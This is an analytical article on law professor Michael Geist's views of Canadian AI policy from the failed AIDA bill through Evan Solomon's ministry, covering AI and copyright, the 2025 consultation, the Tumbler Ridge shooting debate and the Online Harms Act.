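# Michael Geist on Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, and the 2025 shift in AI policy

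## The failed AI bill and Geist's case against it, 2022 to early 2025

In May 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. Solomon soon said he would put the economic benefits of AI ahead of heavy regulation. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government had instead spent two and a half years trying to pass a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), and failed. Michael Geist opposed AIDA and later judged Solomon's policy in newspaper columns, blog posts and testimony to Parliament.

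Geist is a law professor at the University of Ottawa, where he holds the Canada Research Chair in Internet and E-commerce Law. He writes a blog on digital policy, hosts the podcast Law Bytes and contributes op-eds to the Globe and Mail, a national newspaper. He first testified to a House of Commons committee in March 1999, on the bill that became Canada's private-sector privacy law.

### How the bill would have worked

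François-Philippe Champagne, then minister of innovation, science and industry, tabled AIDA on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27. The other two parts would have replaced the private-sector privacy law and created a tribunal for privacy cases. The AI part surprised Canadian AI researchers, according to *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025). The department behind the bill, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), had consulted the public on a broad "digital charter" in 2018, but never on an AI law.

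AIDA covered AI systems in international or interprovincial trade, and its main duties applied to "high-impact" systems. A company that built or ran one would have had to assess the risks of harm and biased output, act to reduce them, monitor the results, keep records, and publish a plain-language description of the system. The law firm Blakes explained in *Federal Government Proposes New Law* that the company would also have had to notify the minister of any "material harm", which the bill did not define. The bill did define "harm", as physical or psychological injury to an individual, damage to property, or economic loss.

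Biased output meant unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. The Government of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, a guide published after the bill, gives credit as an example. A lender's system could consider income, even though income often correlates with race and gender, but it could not use proxies for race or gender as signs of creditworthiness. Fines could reach $10 million or 3 percent of a firm's global revenue, and new criminal offences would have covered reckless or malicious uses that cause serious harm.

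All of this depended on the meaning of "high-impact", which the original text left to regulations that had not yet been written. Elizabeth May, a Green MP, complained of "tautology" in a Commons debate recorded on openparliament.ca and asked when MPs would learn what the bill meant. The government left the definition to regulations so that it could be precise, track foreign rules and change with the technology. Officials named hiring and credit screening, biometric identification, content recommendation and medical triage among the likely candidates. Their timetable allowed six months to consult on the regulations, twelve to draft them, three to consult again and three more to bring them into force, so no company would have had duties under AIDA before 2025.

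The minister would have appointed an AI and Data Commissioner, a new position inside ISED, to help him enforce the act. The commissioner was to start with education and assistance and take on enforcement later.

Ottawa presented AIDA as compatible with the EU AI Act, which was still a draft in 2022 and became law in 2024. Both put the heaviest duties on the riskiest uses. But the European law bans some practices, lists its high-risk uses in the statute and its annexes, and binds public authorities as well as companies. AIDA as tabled had no comparable list, banned no category of AI system, and did not regulate the government's own use of AI.

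### Geist's argument for starting over

Geist worried early about AIDA's dependence on future regulations, and he devoted a Law Bytes episode to it in the summer of 2022, with his Ottawa colleague Florian Martin-Bariteau as guest. MPs were worried too, and in November 2022 the government agreed to hold a separate vote on AIDA, largely because of its vagueness, according to the IAPP (2023), the privacy professionals' association.

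Geist made his full case in April 2023, in reply to an open letter from some of Canada's leading AI experts, organized from the Montreal institute Mila. The signatories asked MPs to support AIDA and move it forward before the summer. They called it "directionally sound" and expected the committee to fix its faults. They saw its reliance on regulations as a strength, because these could adapt as AI changed. They warned that with further delay, the law would fall behind the technology.

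Geist (2023), in *Why the Government Should Hit the Regenerate Button on Its AI Bill*, agreed that Canada needed AI regulation but argued that this bill did not provide it. He wrote that the bill had few principles and little detail, which left nearly all the work to a rule-making process that would take years. He added that a companion document could explain the government's intentions but could not replace legislation, and that there had never been a full public consultation. He suspected that the bill came from a wish to "do something" without much idea of what to do.

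He also thought the letter's timetable was impossible. MPs had at most 43 sitting days before the summer to hold hearings, review every clause and vote, after which the Senate would do its own review. Bundling the bill's three parts made this harder, because committee witnesses usually get five minutes for an opening statement, and an expert on both privacy and AI would have to choose between them. Geist preferred to scrap AIDA, make privacy reform the urgent priority, and hold a real consultation on what AI rules should aim at, what principles should guide them, who should oversee them and how they could stay current. If the government insisted on keeping all three parts, he wanted separate committees to study privacy and AI.

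Geist was right about the timing, since the committee was still going through Bill C-27 clause by clause when the bill died 20 months later. The signatories' fear of a long period with no framework also came true. The government's own two-year schedule supports Geist against the claim that regulations are agile, and Tech Newsday's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* reported that his Ottawa colleague Teresa Scassa made the same point at the time. His column is weaker on the alternative. He listed the questions a consultation should cover but answered none of them, so a reader in 2023 could learn what he disliked in AIDA but little about the law he would have accepted.

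### The hearings, the amendments and the other critics

Champagne opened the committee hearings on 26 September 2023 by announcing that he would amend the bill, but he did not release the wording. Geist (2023) wrote the next day that the minister "broke the hearings before they had really begun", because dozens of witnesses would be discussing a text the government planned to change. The committee demanded the draft amendments two days later. But by mid-October it had told officials that the AI amendments could wait until it reached that part of the bill, so MPs were partly responsible for the delay.

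Geist testified on 26 October, while the wording was still unpublished. Geist (2023), in *Inside the Hearings on Privacy and AI Reform*, recalled his 1999 appearance and said he had not understood then that Parliament's choices would last for decades. He therefore wanted MPs to get AI law right rather than pass it fast, and he could not see why Champagne cared so much about being first. He spoke mostly about privacy, but he also objected to parts of the AI plans. He said enforcement had to be independent, and he found it puzzling that the government wanted to treat search and social media algorithms as high-impact. He also told MPs that the playing field always tilts towards business and that the law should respond with broad coverage, better audits and tough penalties. That remark concerned privacy, but it suggests that Geist does not oppose regulation in general.

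On 28 November the department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), finally supplied the text, with a letter from Champagne urging MPs to pass the bill. Delay, he argued, would leave AI unregulated for many more years, and expectations would be hard to change once the technology had spread. Uncertainty about the rules would also put off investors. The amendments replaced the circular definition with seven classes of use:

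- employment decisions
- decisions about who receives a service, at what price and in what order
- biometric identification and the reading of behaviour or states of mind
- content moderation and ranking by search engines and social media
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

Cabinet could change this list by regulation. The government kept search and social media on it, arguing that moderation software can work against minority speakers and that feedback loops in ranking can harm children. New duties would have required makers of general-purpose systems, which include large chatbots, to assess foreseeable harms, test their safeguards, obtain a third-party assessment and use best efforts to make AI-generated content identifiable. Any AI system that a person could mistake for a human would have had to identify itself as AI.

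These changes met part of Geist's complaint about detail, but eight of the nine duties in the new section on launching a general-purpose system still referred to future regulations. The government moved less on independence. The commissioner gained powers to audit companies, enter premises and test systems, but stayed inside ISED, and the minister kept the power to order remedies. An official defended the arrangement to Hemmadi (2023), in *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*, saying that Canada's competition and patents commissioners also have links to ISED and that an enforcer close to the department would stay in touch with policy on a fast-moving technology. The comparison with other commissioners shows that the design was not unusual, but it does little to address the conflict of interest critics saw in giving these powers to a minister who also had a mandate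 to promote the AI industry.

Brandusescu and Sieber criticized this conflict most forcefully. They compared AI with nuclear power, where governments learned from experience to separate the regulator from the promoter. Champagne had told MPs that officials held more than 300 meetings on Bill C-27 with business leaders, academics and civil society, but Brandusescu and Sieber replied that the meetings were by invitation only and that just nine involved civil society groups. The two McGill University scholars had called for the bill's withdrawal, so their account is not neutral, but only nine meetings with civil society groups is hard to reconcile with a broad consultation.

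Many of the objectors wanted a stronger law. Christelle Tessono, an AI policy researcher, told Hemmadi that AIDA missed harms to whole communities, where no single victim can show an injury, and that it lacked outright bans like the EU's. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) describes briefs in which the Canadian Labour Congress found the bill's protection of workers inadequate and Amnesty International said the same about its protection of human rights. The Assembly of First Nations warned that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations while drafting the bill.

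Others feared for the economy. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, told the committee that the bill would hinder innovation and gave a minister so much power that it was "an affront to Parliament", according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law 'fundamentally flawed,' Parliament told* (2023). In a paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, Sookman (2024) advised Canada to wait and follow the United States and Britain rather than the EU. In *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, worried that Canadian businesses were slow to adopt AI, citing a Statistics Canada finding that only 3.1 percent had done so.

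The two camps agreed that the bill was vague and gave the minister too much discretion, but they wanted opposite things in its place. Geist shared those complaints, and his demand for independent enforcement put him closer to those who wanted more law than to Sookman. In the spring of 2024, nearly 60 civil society groups, companies and experts asked the government to split the AI part of the bill from the privacy part, but the government kept them together. Geist interviewed Andrew Clement, a University of Toronto professor prominent in the campaign, for the Law Bytes episode *Andrew Clement on Calls to Separate Privacy Reform and Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024).

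### The end of the bill and the months before the election

On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and that the Governor General had agreed to prorogue Parliament. Prorogation ended the session and every bill still before Parliament, including Bill C-27, which had never reached a final vote in the House.

Critics gave different explanations for the bill's failure. Attard-Frost, writing that month, blamed its unclear scope, the narrow consultation and a collapsing government. Geist (2025), in *Why Years of Canadian Digital Policy Is Either Dead ... or Likely to Die*, put more weight on politics. He wrote that the Liberals had rarely treated digital policy as a priority and that Bill C-27 fell to "political disinterest". Prorogation alone does not show that AIDA was flawed, since it also killed a cybersecurity bill that needed only a numbering correction. But together, the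 two accounts can explain why a bill tabled in June 2022 was still in committee. It was badly prepared and needed more parliamentary time than the government was willing to give it.

Geist called AIDA "poorly developed" and thought the effort to regulate AI might be finished for good, because the United States under Donald Trump was moving towards lighter rules. He expected American pressure to also threaten measures that had already passed, especially the digital services tax and the payments Canada demanded from streaming and internet companies. He did not regret AIDA's failure, and in 2026 he warned against reviving it.

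By February he saw the failure as an opportunity. His keynote at an Ottawa conference on 11 February was to argue for rebuilding digital policy around consumers, access and innovation, according to the programme of the Canadian Internet Society's *Digital Access Day* (2025). He expected little from the election campaign that began in March. Introducing a recording of *My Digital Access Day Keynote* that month, Geist (2025) thought it "certainly possible" that AI regulation would "merit a mention". In April he turned to the parties' collection of voters' data, which he had criticized before the committee in 2023, saying that parties should not exempt themselves from the privacy rules they set for business.

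The Liberals won the 28 April election under Carney. A week later, in Law Bytes' *What Will Canadian Digital Policy Look Like* (2025), Geist noted that digital policy had played no major role in the election and listed the fate of the lapsed bills among the questions facing the new government.

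## The new minister, his first statements and Geist's response, May to October 2025

Carney announced his cabinet on 13 May 2025 and gave the new AI post to Solomon, who had won his first seat, Toronto Centre, two weeks earlier. The post had no department of its own. Solomon had spent more than two decades in broadcasting, including as host of political programmes on CBC and CTV, and had been an executive at Eurasia Group, a political risk firm, according to the Government of Canada's *The Honourable Evan Solomon* (2025).

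Geist called Solomon "smart and tech savvy" and "an excellent choice" for the post in The Canadian Press' *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025), and he expected calls for quick regulation even though governments elsewhere were turning towards innovation. He also wondered who in cabinet would handle questions such as AI and copyright.

Most other reactions were friendly too. Benjamin Bergen, who leads the Council of Canadian Innovators, a tech lobby group, told the same reporters that Canada needed to "move faster and think bigger". The Canadian Bar Association's *Welcome letter to the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation* (2025) reminded Solomon that its privacy lawyers had supported the aim of Bill C-27 but not its wording. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia, a digital rights group, welcomed some distance between AI and ISED. In The Hill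 Times' *Researcher, advocacy group hoping for ‘cabinet co-ordination’ on digital files*, he asked for a thorough public consultation before any new AI law.

### "Solomon's Choice"

Geist set out his doubts that week in a Globe and Mail op-ed. *Solomon's Choice* described the new office as "an impossible job dressed up in ambition". He thought the Trudeau government's mix of big spending promises and a poorly thought-out law had left companies confused and civil society frustrated.

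Geist doubted that more federal money would help. He expected companies to ask Solomon for hundreds of millions of dollars for computing infrastructure and help in adopting AI. But worldwide AI investment was already in the hundreds of billions, so he thought Ottawa's share would never be more than a "rounding error". Geist accepted that the government could help domestic companies grow, but he thought Solomon would have failed if funding announcements became the hallmark of his time in office. He cited federal spending on electric vehicle factories and on e-commerce as warnings.

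The arithmetic is right, since the $2 billion computing programme Solomon inherited is about one percent of $200 billion. But Canada's share of world spending is a poor measure of what the money does at home. Through the same programme, the government promised Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models, up to $240 million, a large sum for a single company. The record of earlier subsidies is better evidence for Geist's view, but he only mentioned it, without explaining why AI subsidies would fail in the same way.

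His argument about regulation started from the "Brussels effect", the European Union's power to set rules for the rest of the world. A company that wants to sell in the large European market must follow European law there, and often finds it cheaper to follow that law everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Other governments may then copy the law. Wolters Kluwer's *Canada’s Changing AI-Copyright Policy Discourse*, a blog post by a copyright scholar, describes European influence as rising in Canada while Trudeau was still in office.

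Geist thought an "anti-Brussels effect" was emerging in AI. Europe had regulated while the companies and the technology were young, and countries that hoped to lead in AI now saw its law as a mistake to avoid. Under Donald Trump, the United States offered them an alternative that put growth ahead of restrictive rules. In paNOW's *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025), the Canadian Press also described a global change of attitude and dated it to February 2025, when US Vice President JD Vance attacked AI regulation at a summit in Paris.

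Governments had changed their minds, but there is less evidence that European law had done any damage. Ankesh Chandaria, head of the AI Safety Foundation, noted in the magazine Policy Options that critics of the EU AI Act often cite the low share of European firms using AI, 11 percent against a target of 75 percent by 2030. The act was too new to explain that gap. Geist also exaggerated when he wrote that Trudeau's bill "largely mirrored" the European approach, since AIDA as tabled left out much of the European law. He still takes European influence seriously, and in September 2026, after trade talks with Washington collapsed, he warned that closer ties with the EU would bring pressure to adopt its digital rules.

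In the column, Geist wrote that Canada risked losing companies and capital to the United States if it adopted a European-style law, and faced "real-world AI harms without an effective regulatory response" if it followed the American approach. He wrote that Solomon could not stay neutral and that Canada would have "to pick a side". Geist did not say which side he preferred, though he criticized the European one much more harshly.

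Geist ended by asking who would be in charge of AI. The industry department, now under Mélanie Joly, had written the AI bill. Steven Guilbeault's heritage department had a say in copyright, and Public Safety, Justice and the Treasury Board were also involved. Geist predicted that AI would become a "shared responsibility", with long delays while officials sought consensus and protected their departments' authority.

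Geist's colleague Martin-Bariteau told The Hill Times that AIDA and the online harms bill had both covered platforms' algorithms and content moderation, so two departments had proposed two regulators for the same problem. A civil society letter that month, carried by the news site Scoop, attributed the failure of digital reforms to competing departments. Ryan Grant, an AI and supercomputing specialist at Queen's University, was less concerned about a minister without a department, because ISED already had people working on AI. But those staff could not settle a disagreement between ministers, which Geist feared would cause delay.

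### What Solomon said in June

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June, at an Ottawa conference held by the think tank Canada 2020. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", or giving them too much weight. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025) reported that he compared AI innovation to a bucking bronco and said regulation should not try to saddle the horse but "make sure that the horse doesn't kick people in the face". That meant protecting data and privacy first and adding other rules in steps.

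He named four priorities:

- scale, or helping Canadian AI companies grow
- adoption of AI by business and government
- public trust in the technology
- sovereignty, or Canadian control over it

Solomon argued against stricter rules mostly by pointing to other countries. He said that the United States and China did not want any constraint and that a purely Canadian solution would be a "waste of time". He also ruled out a consultation with 5,000 people, according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. In late October, he told an audience in Montreal that 6,500 people had filled in the online form for his new AI strategy.

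Solomon said AI adoption could raise Canada's GDP by up to eight percent. BetaKit contrasted this with a National Bureau of Economic Research study of 7,000 workplaces, which found limited productivity gains from chatbots. The study covered the chatbots in use at the time, so it is weak evidence about later systems, but Solomon's figure was also the upper end of a forecast.

Solomon told the conference that reaching these goals would take billions of dollars. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says* that Solomon also wanted the government to buy from companies such as Cohere and Ada, which makes customer service software, because a federal contract would help them attract investors. Two weeks later he opened applications for a $300 million fund to help companies pay for computing power. This looked like the ministry of funding announcements that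 Geist had warned about, though Solomon promised to be selective. BetaKit's *“Light, tight, right” regulation* reported that he told executives in Toronto, "We can't run a sprinkler system on innovation." Geist's column did not consider government contracts, which differ from grants because the state gets a service in return.

Solomon was vague about AIDA at first. On 10 June he said the old bill was "not gone" but that the government had to re-examine it in a new environment. The bill was dead, so he must have meant its contents. He was clearer on 23 June, in an interview with the business site The Logic. Hemmadi (2025) wrote in *Liberals won’t reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues* that the government would not reintroduce AIDA wholesale, but was considering which parts to revive and would consult on new rules before introducing them. Solomon told BetaKit the same week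 that "we are not going to just repeat what happened" and that regulation should be "light, tight, right". He did not say which parts of AIDA might return. When he promised legislation in October, he gave deepfakes, data transfers and children's data as examples.

### Did Canada have to pick a side?

At the Toronto event on 23 June, Solomon declined to choose between the options Geist had given him. He said Canada could not "regulate alone to stifle innovation", but he also rejected a "Wild West" with no rules.

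In *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (2025), Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposed a more definite middle course called "regulatory markets". She had developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable and license private firms to keep AI systems within that level. These firms would compete for customers, and businesses that bought their services could receive some legal protection. She gave the example of Armilla AI, a Toronto start-up that assesses and insures AI systems. A market would need many more such firms, though, and officials would need considerable expertise to tell whether the private regulators were doing their job.

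Chandaria also rejected the choice between the European and American approaches, but he wanted more public control than Hadfield did. Under his plan, citizens would help decide how much risk was acceptable, Parliament would review high-impact uses of AI, and the government would fund safety research. He pointed out that the US House of Representatives had voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate had rejected it. American states remained free to regulate AI, so the American model was less uniform than Geist made it sound when he contrasted it with Europe's.

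Several people wanted Solomon to go further. Mike Murchison, the chief executive of Ada, one of the companies Solomon had praised, called for the government to bring back Bill C-27 with added provisions to treat AI as a public good. EU commissioner Michael McGrath said at the Montreal conference in October that accountability "comes alive through rules", according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws*. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, called strong enforcement "low-hanging fruit". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila, wanted Canada to align its rules with those of its allies and seek international treaties.

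Geist was right that Canada had to decide whether to pass a general AI law like Europe's, and Solomon largely made that decision when he shelved AIDA and cited American and Chinese resistance to regulation. But a country can take most other measures with or without such a law, including modernizing its privacy law, banning sexual deepfakes and making AI companies disclose their training data. Solomon's middle course was therefore possible, but by October 2025 he had not introduced a bill, and the phrase "light, tight, right" did not specify companies' duties. He later complained that people seized on the word "light", according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI regulation will be “airtight” on bias, racism, and hate*.

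### Geist takes up the minister's phrase

Geist first mentioned Solomon's new position in passing, in an early July op-ed about the digital services tax, which Carney had just dropped under American pressure. As quoted in Freezenet's *Canada Finally Rescinds Digital Services Tax*, he listed the AI bill among the cases in which Ottawa had talked tough and then looked for a way out. He wrote that, according to Solomon, the bill "will not be re-introduced". He did not mention that parts of it might be. In the same op-ed, Geist (2025) called for a "tech regulation reset" that would begin with privacy, data sovereignty and competition law.

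On 8 August, in *Carney's Digital Recalibration*, Geist (2025) called the June speech "a significant shift" and welcomed the government's broader change of direction on digital policy. His main reservation was about Bill C-2, a border bill that would have given police and security agencies wider access to digital data.

On 29 October Geist used Solomon's phrase in an argument about copyright when he testified to the House of Commons heritage committee, which was studying AI and the creative industries. Developers train AI models by copying and analysing enormous numbers of texts, songs and images, a practice copyright lawyers call text and data mining. Canada's Copyright Act has no specific exception for this practice, but it does allow "fair dealing", the use of works without permission for research, education and a few other purposes.

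In *We Need More Canada in the Training Data*, Geist (2025) told MPs that AI output rarely infringes copyright, because it may resemble a work without copying it. Many lawsuits concerned training, but few had led to liability so far. He said that "over-indexing on AI regulation" in copyright would make Canada uncompetitive and lead developers to build their models elsewhere. He therefore wanted to keep fair dealing effective and add an exception for text and data mining, as the EU had done.

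He also argued that requiring AI companies to pay would hurt creators, because the companies would leave Canadian works out of their training data and Canada would become less visible in AI answers. He compared this with the Online News Act, which required platforms to pay for news and led Meta to block news links in Canada. To get "more Canada in the training data", he recommended cheaper access to works, disclosure of datasets, and public AI systems that use Canadian content.

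The Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Evidence* (2025) records MPs pressing Geist on the details. He said creators should be able to opt out of training, but that the existing method was poor. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell search engines which pages to skip, and many AI companies rely on the same file, so a site that refuses training may also disappear from search results. Geist wanted a separate signal for AI. He did not oppose payment where companies saw value in a work, but warned that the amounts would disappoint many creators. He called privacy reform "job one" and criticized Solomon's 30-day consultation as too narrow.

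One MP quoted the May column and asked whether there was a middle ground between the American and European approaches. "I think we are struggling to find one," Geist answered, because capital and people can move. His own position was a middle course, though. He opposed a European-style AI act but recommended a copyright exception close to the EU's, which lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the rights.

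Geist was using Solomon's words to support a position on copyright that Solomon had not taken. In June Solomon told Hemmadi that, in principle, creators have a right to compensation and that AI might need "some kind of compensatory structure", but he wanted to see what the courts decided.

### The creators' reply

Chip Sutherland, a music lawyer who manages the singer Feist, told the committee that using works without permission or payment is stealing. He compared the opt-out to finding a stranger watching baseball in his living room who says there was no opt-out sign on the door. He added that if one singer's songs were such a tiny part of the data, AI companies could easily do without them. Véronique Guèvremont, a law professor at Laval University, said artists who opt out can hardly ever check whether companies have stopped using their work. She cited a forecast by an international confederation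 of authors' societies that creators could lose nearly a quarter of their revenue by 2028.

Hugh Stephens, who blogs on copyright, gave the most detailed answer in *We need more Canada in the Training Data, but through Licensing*. He argued that training makes complete copies of works, which infringe copyright unless fair dealing covers them, whatever the model later produces. He said creators were asking only for existing law to be applied, not for a new duty to pay. Publishers were already selling licences to AI companies, he said, and an exception would remove the reason to buy them. He blamed a similar collapse on the 2012 education exception, after which schools outside Quebec stopped paying for reproduction licences.

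The evidence on whether AI companies will do without Canadian material, as Geist fears, is mixed. Nikita Roy, a data scientist and journalist, told the committee that ChatGPT no longer showed news from the Canadian publishers suing its maker, OpenAI, and used other sources to answer questions about Canada. This supports Geist, although the cause was a lawsuit and the example concerns search results rather than training. The licensing deals support Stephens, but mainly for publishers with large catalogues. As Geist told the MPs, a small press or a little-known songwriter has less to sell.

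One law would also be unlikely to cause both of the harms Geist predicted. If developers can escape Canadian copyright rules by training abroad, they can keep using Canadian works there, and the works stay in the data. The rules would push works out only if they also covered foreign companies that serve Canadians, and then moving would not help developers. Parliament could write either kind of law. Geist's reading of the court cases is uncertain too. The scholar writing for Wolters Kluwer, who also wants an exception, cautioned that American fair use may not match Canada's more restrictive fair dealing.

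In April 2026 the committee sided with the creators. Its recommendations, published by the House of Commons, would bar developers from training on copyrighted works without the owner's prior consent. In *AI Without Canada*, Geist (2026) objected that most of the 43 witnesses represented rights holders or cultural industries, and that the committee admitted in its report that there was no consensus on how to balance innovation with protection. He wrote that opt-in consent would make Canada an outlier, since the EU lets owners opt out, Japan permits training with few limits, and Singapore has an exception that covers commercial use.

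His list did not include Australia, which had ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception three days before he testified, so Canada would have had at least one close peer if it had insisted on permission. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later said that the work of Australian creators was "not up for grabs", as quoted by Stephens in *AI Training and Copyright Licensing*.

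## The consultation, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and Geist's alternative law, October 2025 to April 2026

Solomon's department was already collecting opinions on a new AI strategy when Geist testified to the heritage committee. The consultation, which the government called a "sprint", ran from 1 to 31 October 2025. Solomon appointed a task force of 28 people from universities, companies and non-profit groups to advise him on eight themes, from research and talent to security. He had planned to present the strategy by the end of the year but later postponed it to 2026.

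### A consultation summarized by AI

More than 11,300 people and organizations took part, according to the official summary, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). They gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. The task force delivered 32 reports, and nearly 300 other submissions arrived. ISED called it the largest public consultation in its history. But respondents chose to take part, so their answers do not measure what Canadians in general think.

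Scassa pointed out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the short deadline favoured people with time and resources. Civil society groups objected to the deadline, to survey questions they considered biased and to the make-up of the task force. They boycotted the sprint and set up their own People's Consultation on AI. The task force had no Black member until Black academics protested and the government added a law student. Scassa thought ISED should have learned from the criticism of AIDA how much people want a say in AI policy.

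ISED used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers into themes. Human reviewers checked the work at several stages, and ISED reported that the system put at least 90 percent of responses in the right category. Officials processed the task force reports the same way and copied or paraphrased some of the models' text in the summary, which came out on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). A 90 percent success rate could still leave more than 6,000 answers in the wrong category, and it does not measure whether the summary gives each opinion due weight.

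Geist repeated the exercise by uploading all 32 expert reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, and asking for the main themes and disagreements. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, he concluded that officials had softened the experts' advice into "government-speak". The experts warned that slow procurement and funding decisions were holding Canada back, but he found no admission in the summary that delay might already have done damage. Some experts saw the lack of domestic capital as a basic limit on the growth of AI companies. Some feared that grants protect companies from the market and wanted the government to buy the companies' products instead. Some wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and hurt Canadian firms.

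Geist's method has an obvious weakness: he compared one AI summary with two others, but he had asked his tools for disagreements, while ISED had used its models to find common themes. Different instructions can produce different summaries even if nobody wants to hide anything. His test could show where to look in the reports, but not how many experts held the views ISED left out or why it omitted them.

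A BetaKit reporter read all 348 pages, and the resulting article, *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, supports him on the main point, listing plenty of conflicting advice. Daniel Debow, who chairs the group Build Canada, wanted "clear and lightweight" rules and told the government not to revive AIDA. Mary Wells, the dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, cited the EU AI Act as an example of how to rule out the most dangerous uses. Sonia Sennik of Creative Destruction Lab, which supports start-ups, asked for "procurement over grants", while other members proposed new funding programmes.

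Geist did overstate how much was missing from ISED's summary. ISED reported "broad consensus" on modernizing procurement among the experts, along with calls for the government to become an early customer of AI companies. It also reported that experts recommended both grants and government contracts, but left out some experts' view that grants did harm.

BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reported that ISED did not explain how it weighted the answers or what prompts it gave the models. ISED also gave no numbers for any opinion, so readers of the summary can't tell whether a "strong call" came from half the respondents or only a few.

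Scassa compared the body of the summary with its conclusion. In the body, members of the public asked for "meaningful regulation", penalties and strict liability laws. In the conclusion, ISED reported a general consensus that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance, supported by certification, audits and AI literacy programmes. Scassa considered these tools little more than self-regulation unless backed by law, and called the result "a rather convenient consensus". The conclusion mentioned strict liability only as a security measure. Scassa thought officials had toned down the public's demand for regulation, which is compatible with Geist's view that they had hidden the experts' doubts about it.

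Scassa also gave ISED credit for publishing the expert reports and the raw survey data immediately, which let Geist do his check. Geist praised the release too when he spoke to MPs in March, but told them the summary read like "what we want you to think we heard".

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ten days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June over messages that included scenarios of gun violence, but had not told the police.

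O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Solomon. After an automated system flagged the account, human reviewers considered whether to ban the user and whether to alert the police. They banned the user but did not alert the police, because they did not see "credible and imminent planning". The shooter also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

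Solomon summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa on 24 February. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that he was disappointed that they offered no substantial new safety measures. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would impose changes if the company did not make them very quickly, according to The Logic. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria in the preceding months, that reviewers could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that they would report the same account today.

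On 4 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised Solomon that the company would give him a report on its systems for identifying high-risk users and set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Global News (2026) reported that Solomon also planned to ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body, to examine the company's model. He insisted his approach to regulation had not changed, though "the urgency has changed". In BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, he said a law on reporting threats would be compatible with "light, tight, right".

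### Should AI companies have to call the police?

Geist opposed such a law in the Globe and Mail. A reporting law would make companies monitor what people tell a chatbot, whereas most debate about AI content concerns what the chatbot tells people, for example about suicide or medicine. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist warned that a low threshold for reporting could expose users to police investigations "or worse", and that the same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He wanted people to judge OpenAI by its procedures and whether it had followed them.

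In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, added a practical objection. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions, but Diab argued that an AI company would have to predict violence from text that may be fiction, role play or venting. He expected companies to report too much to protect themselves. In Tumbler Ridge, the police knew far more than OpenAI did. They had answered several mental-health calls at the shooter's home and had seized guns from the household, and the guns' lawful owner then petitioned to get them back.

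These are good reasons to reject a low threshold for reporting, but they do not rule out a narrow duty to report. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, agreed that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), she predicted that a legal minimum would probably differ little from OpenAI's existing policy. But she thought police should hear about a serious threat even if it is not imminent, and OpenAI's looser criteria moved in that direction. Geist also wrote that the government should develop uniform standards if the companies' published ones turned out to be too strict.

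### The Online Harms Act

Several experts wanted to regulate chatbots through a new version of the Online Harms Act, which the Trudeau government had introduced in February 2024 and which died before the 2025 election. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-63* (2024) would have required large social media services to reduce users' exposure to harmful content, protect children and submit safety plans to a new Digital Safety Commission. It defined a social media service as one whose main purpose is communication among users, which excluded chatbots.

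Geist argued that extending the bill to chatbots would undo its privacy safeguards. Section 6 exempted private messages, and under section 7 companies did not have to search proactively for harmful content, apart from material that sexually victimizes children. The government had added these limits after its 2021 proposal for proactive monitoring and fast reports to the police caused an outcry. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist compared a conversation with a chatbot to a private message or a search query, because it has no audience. Finding dangerous users would mean analysing these conversations.

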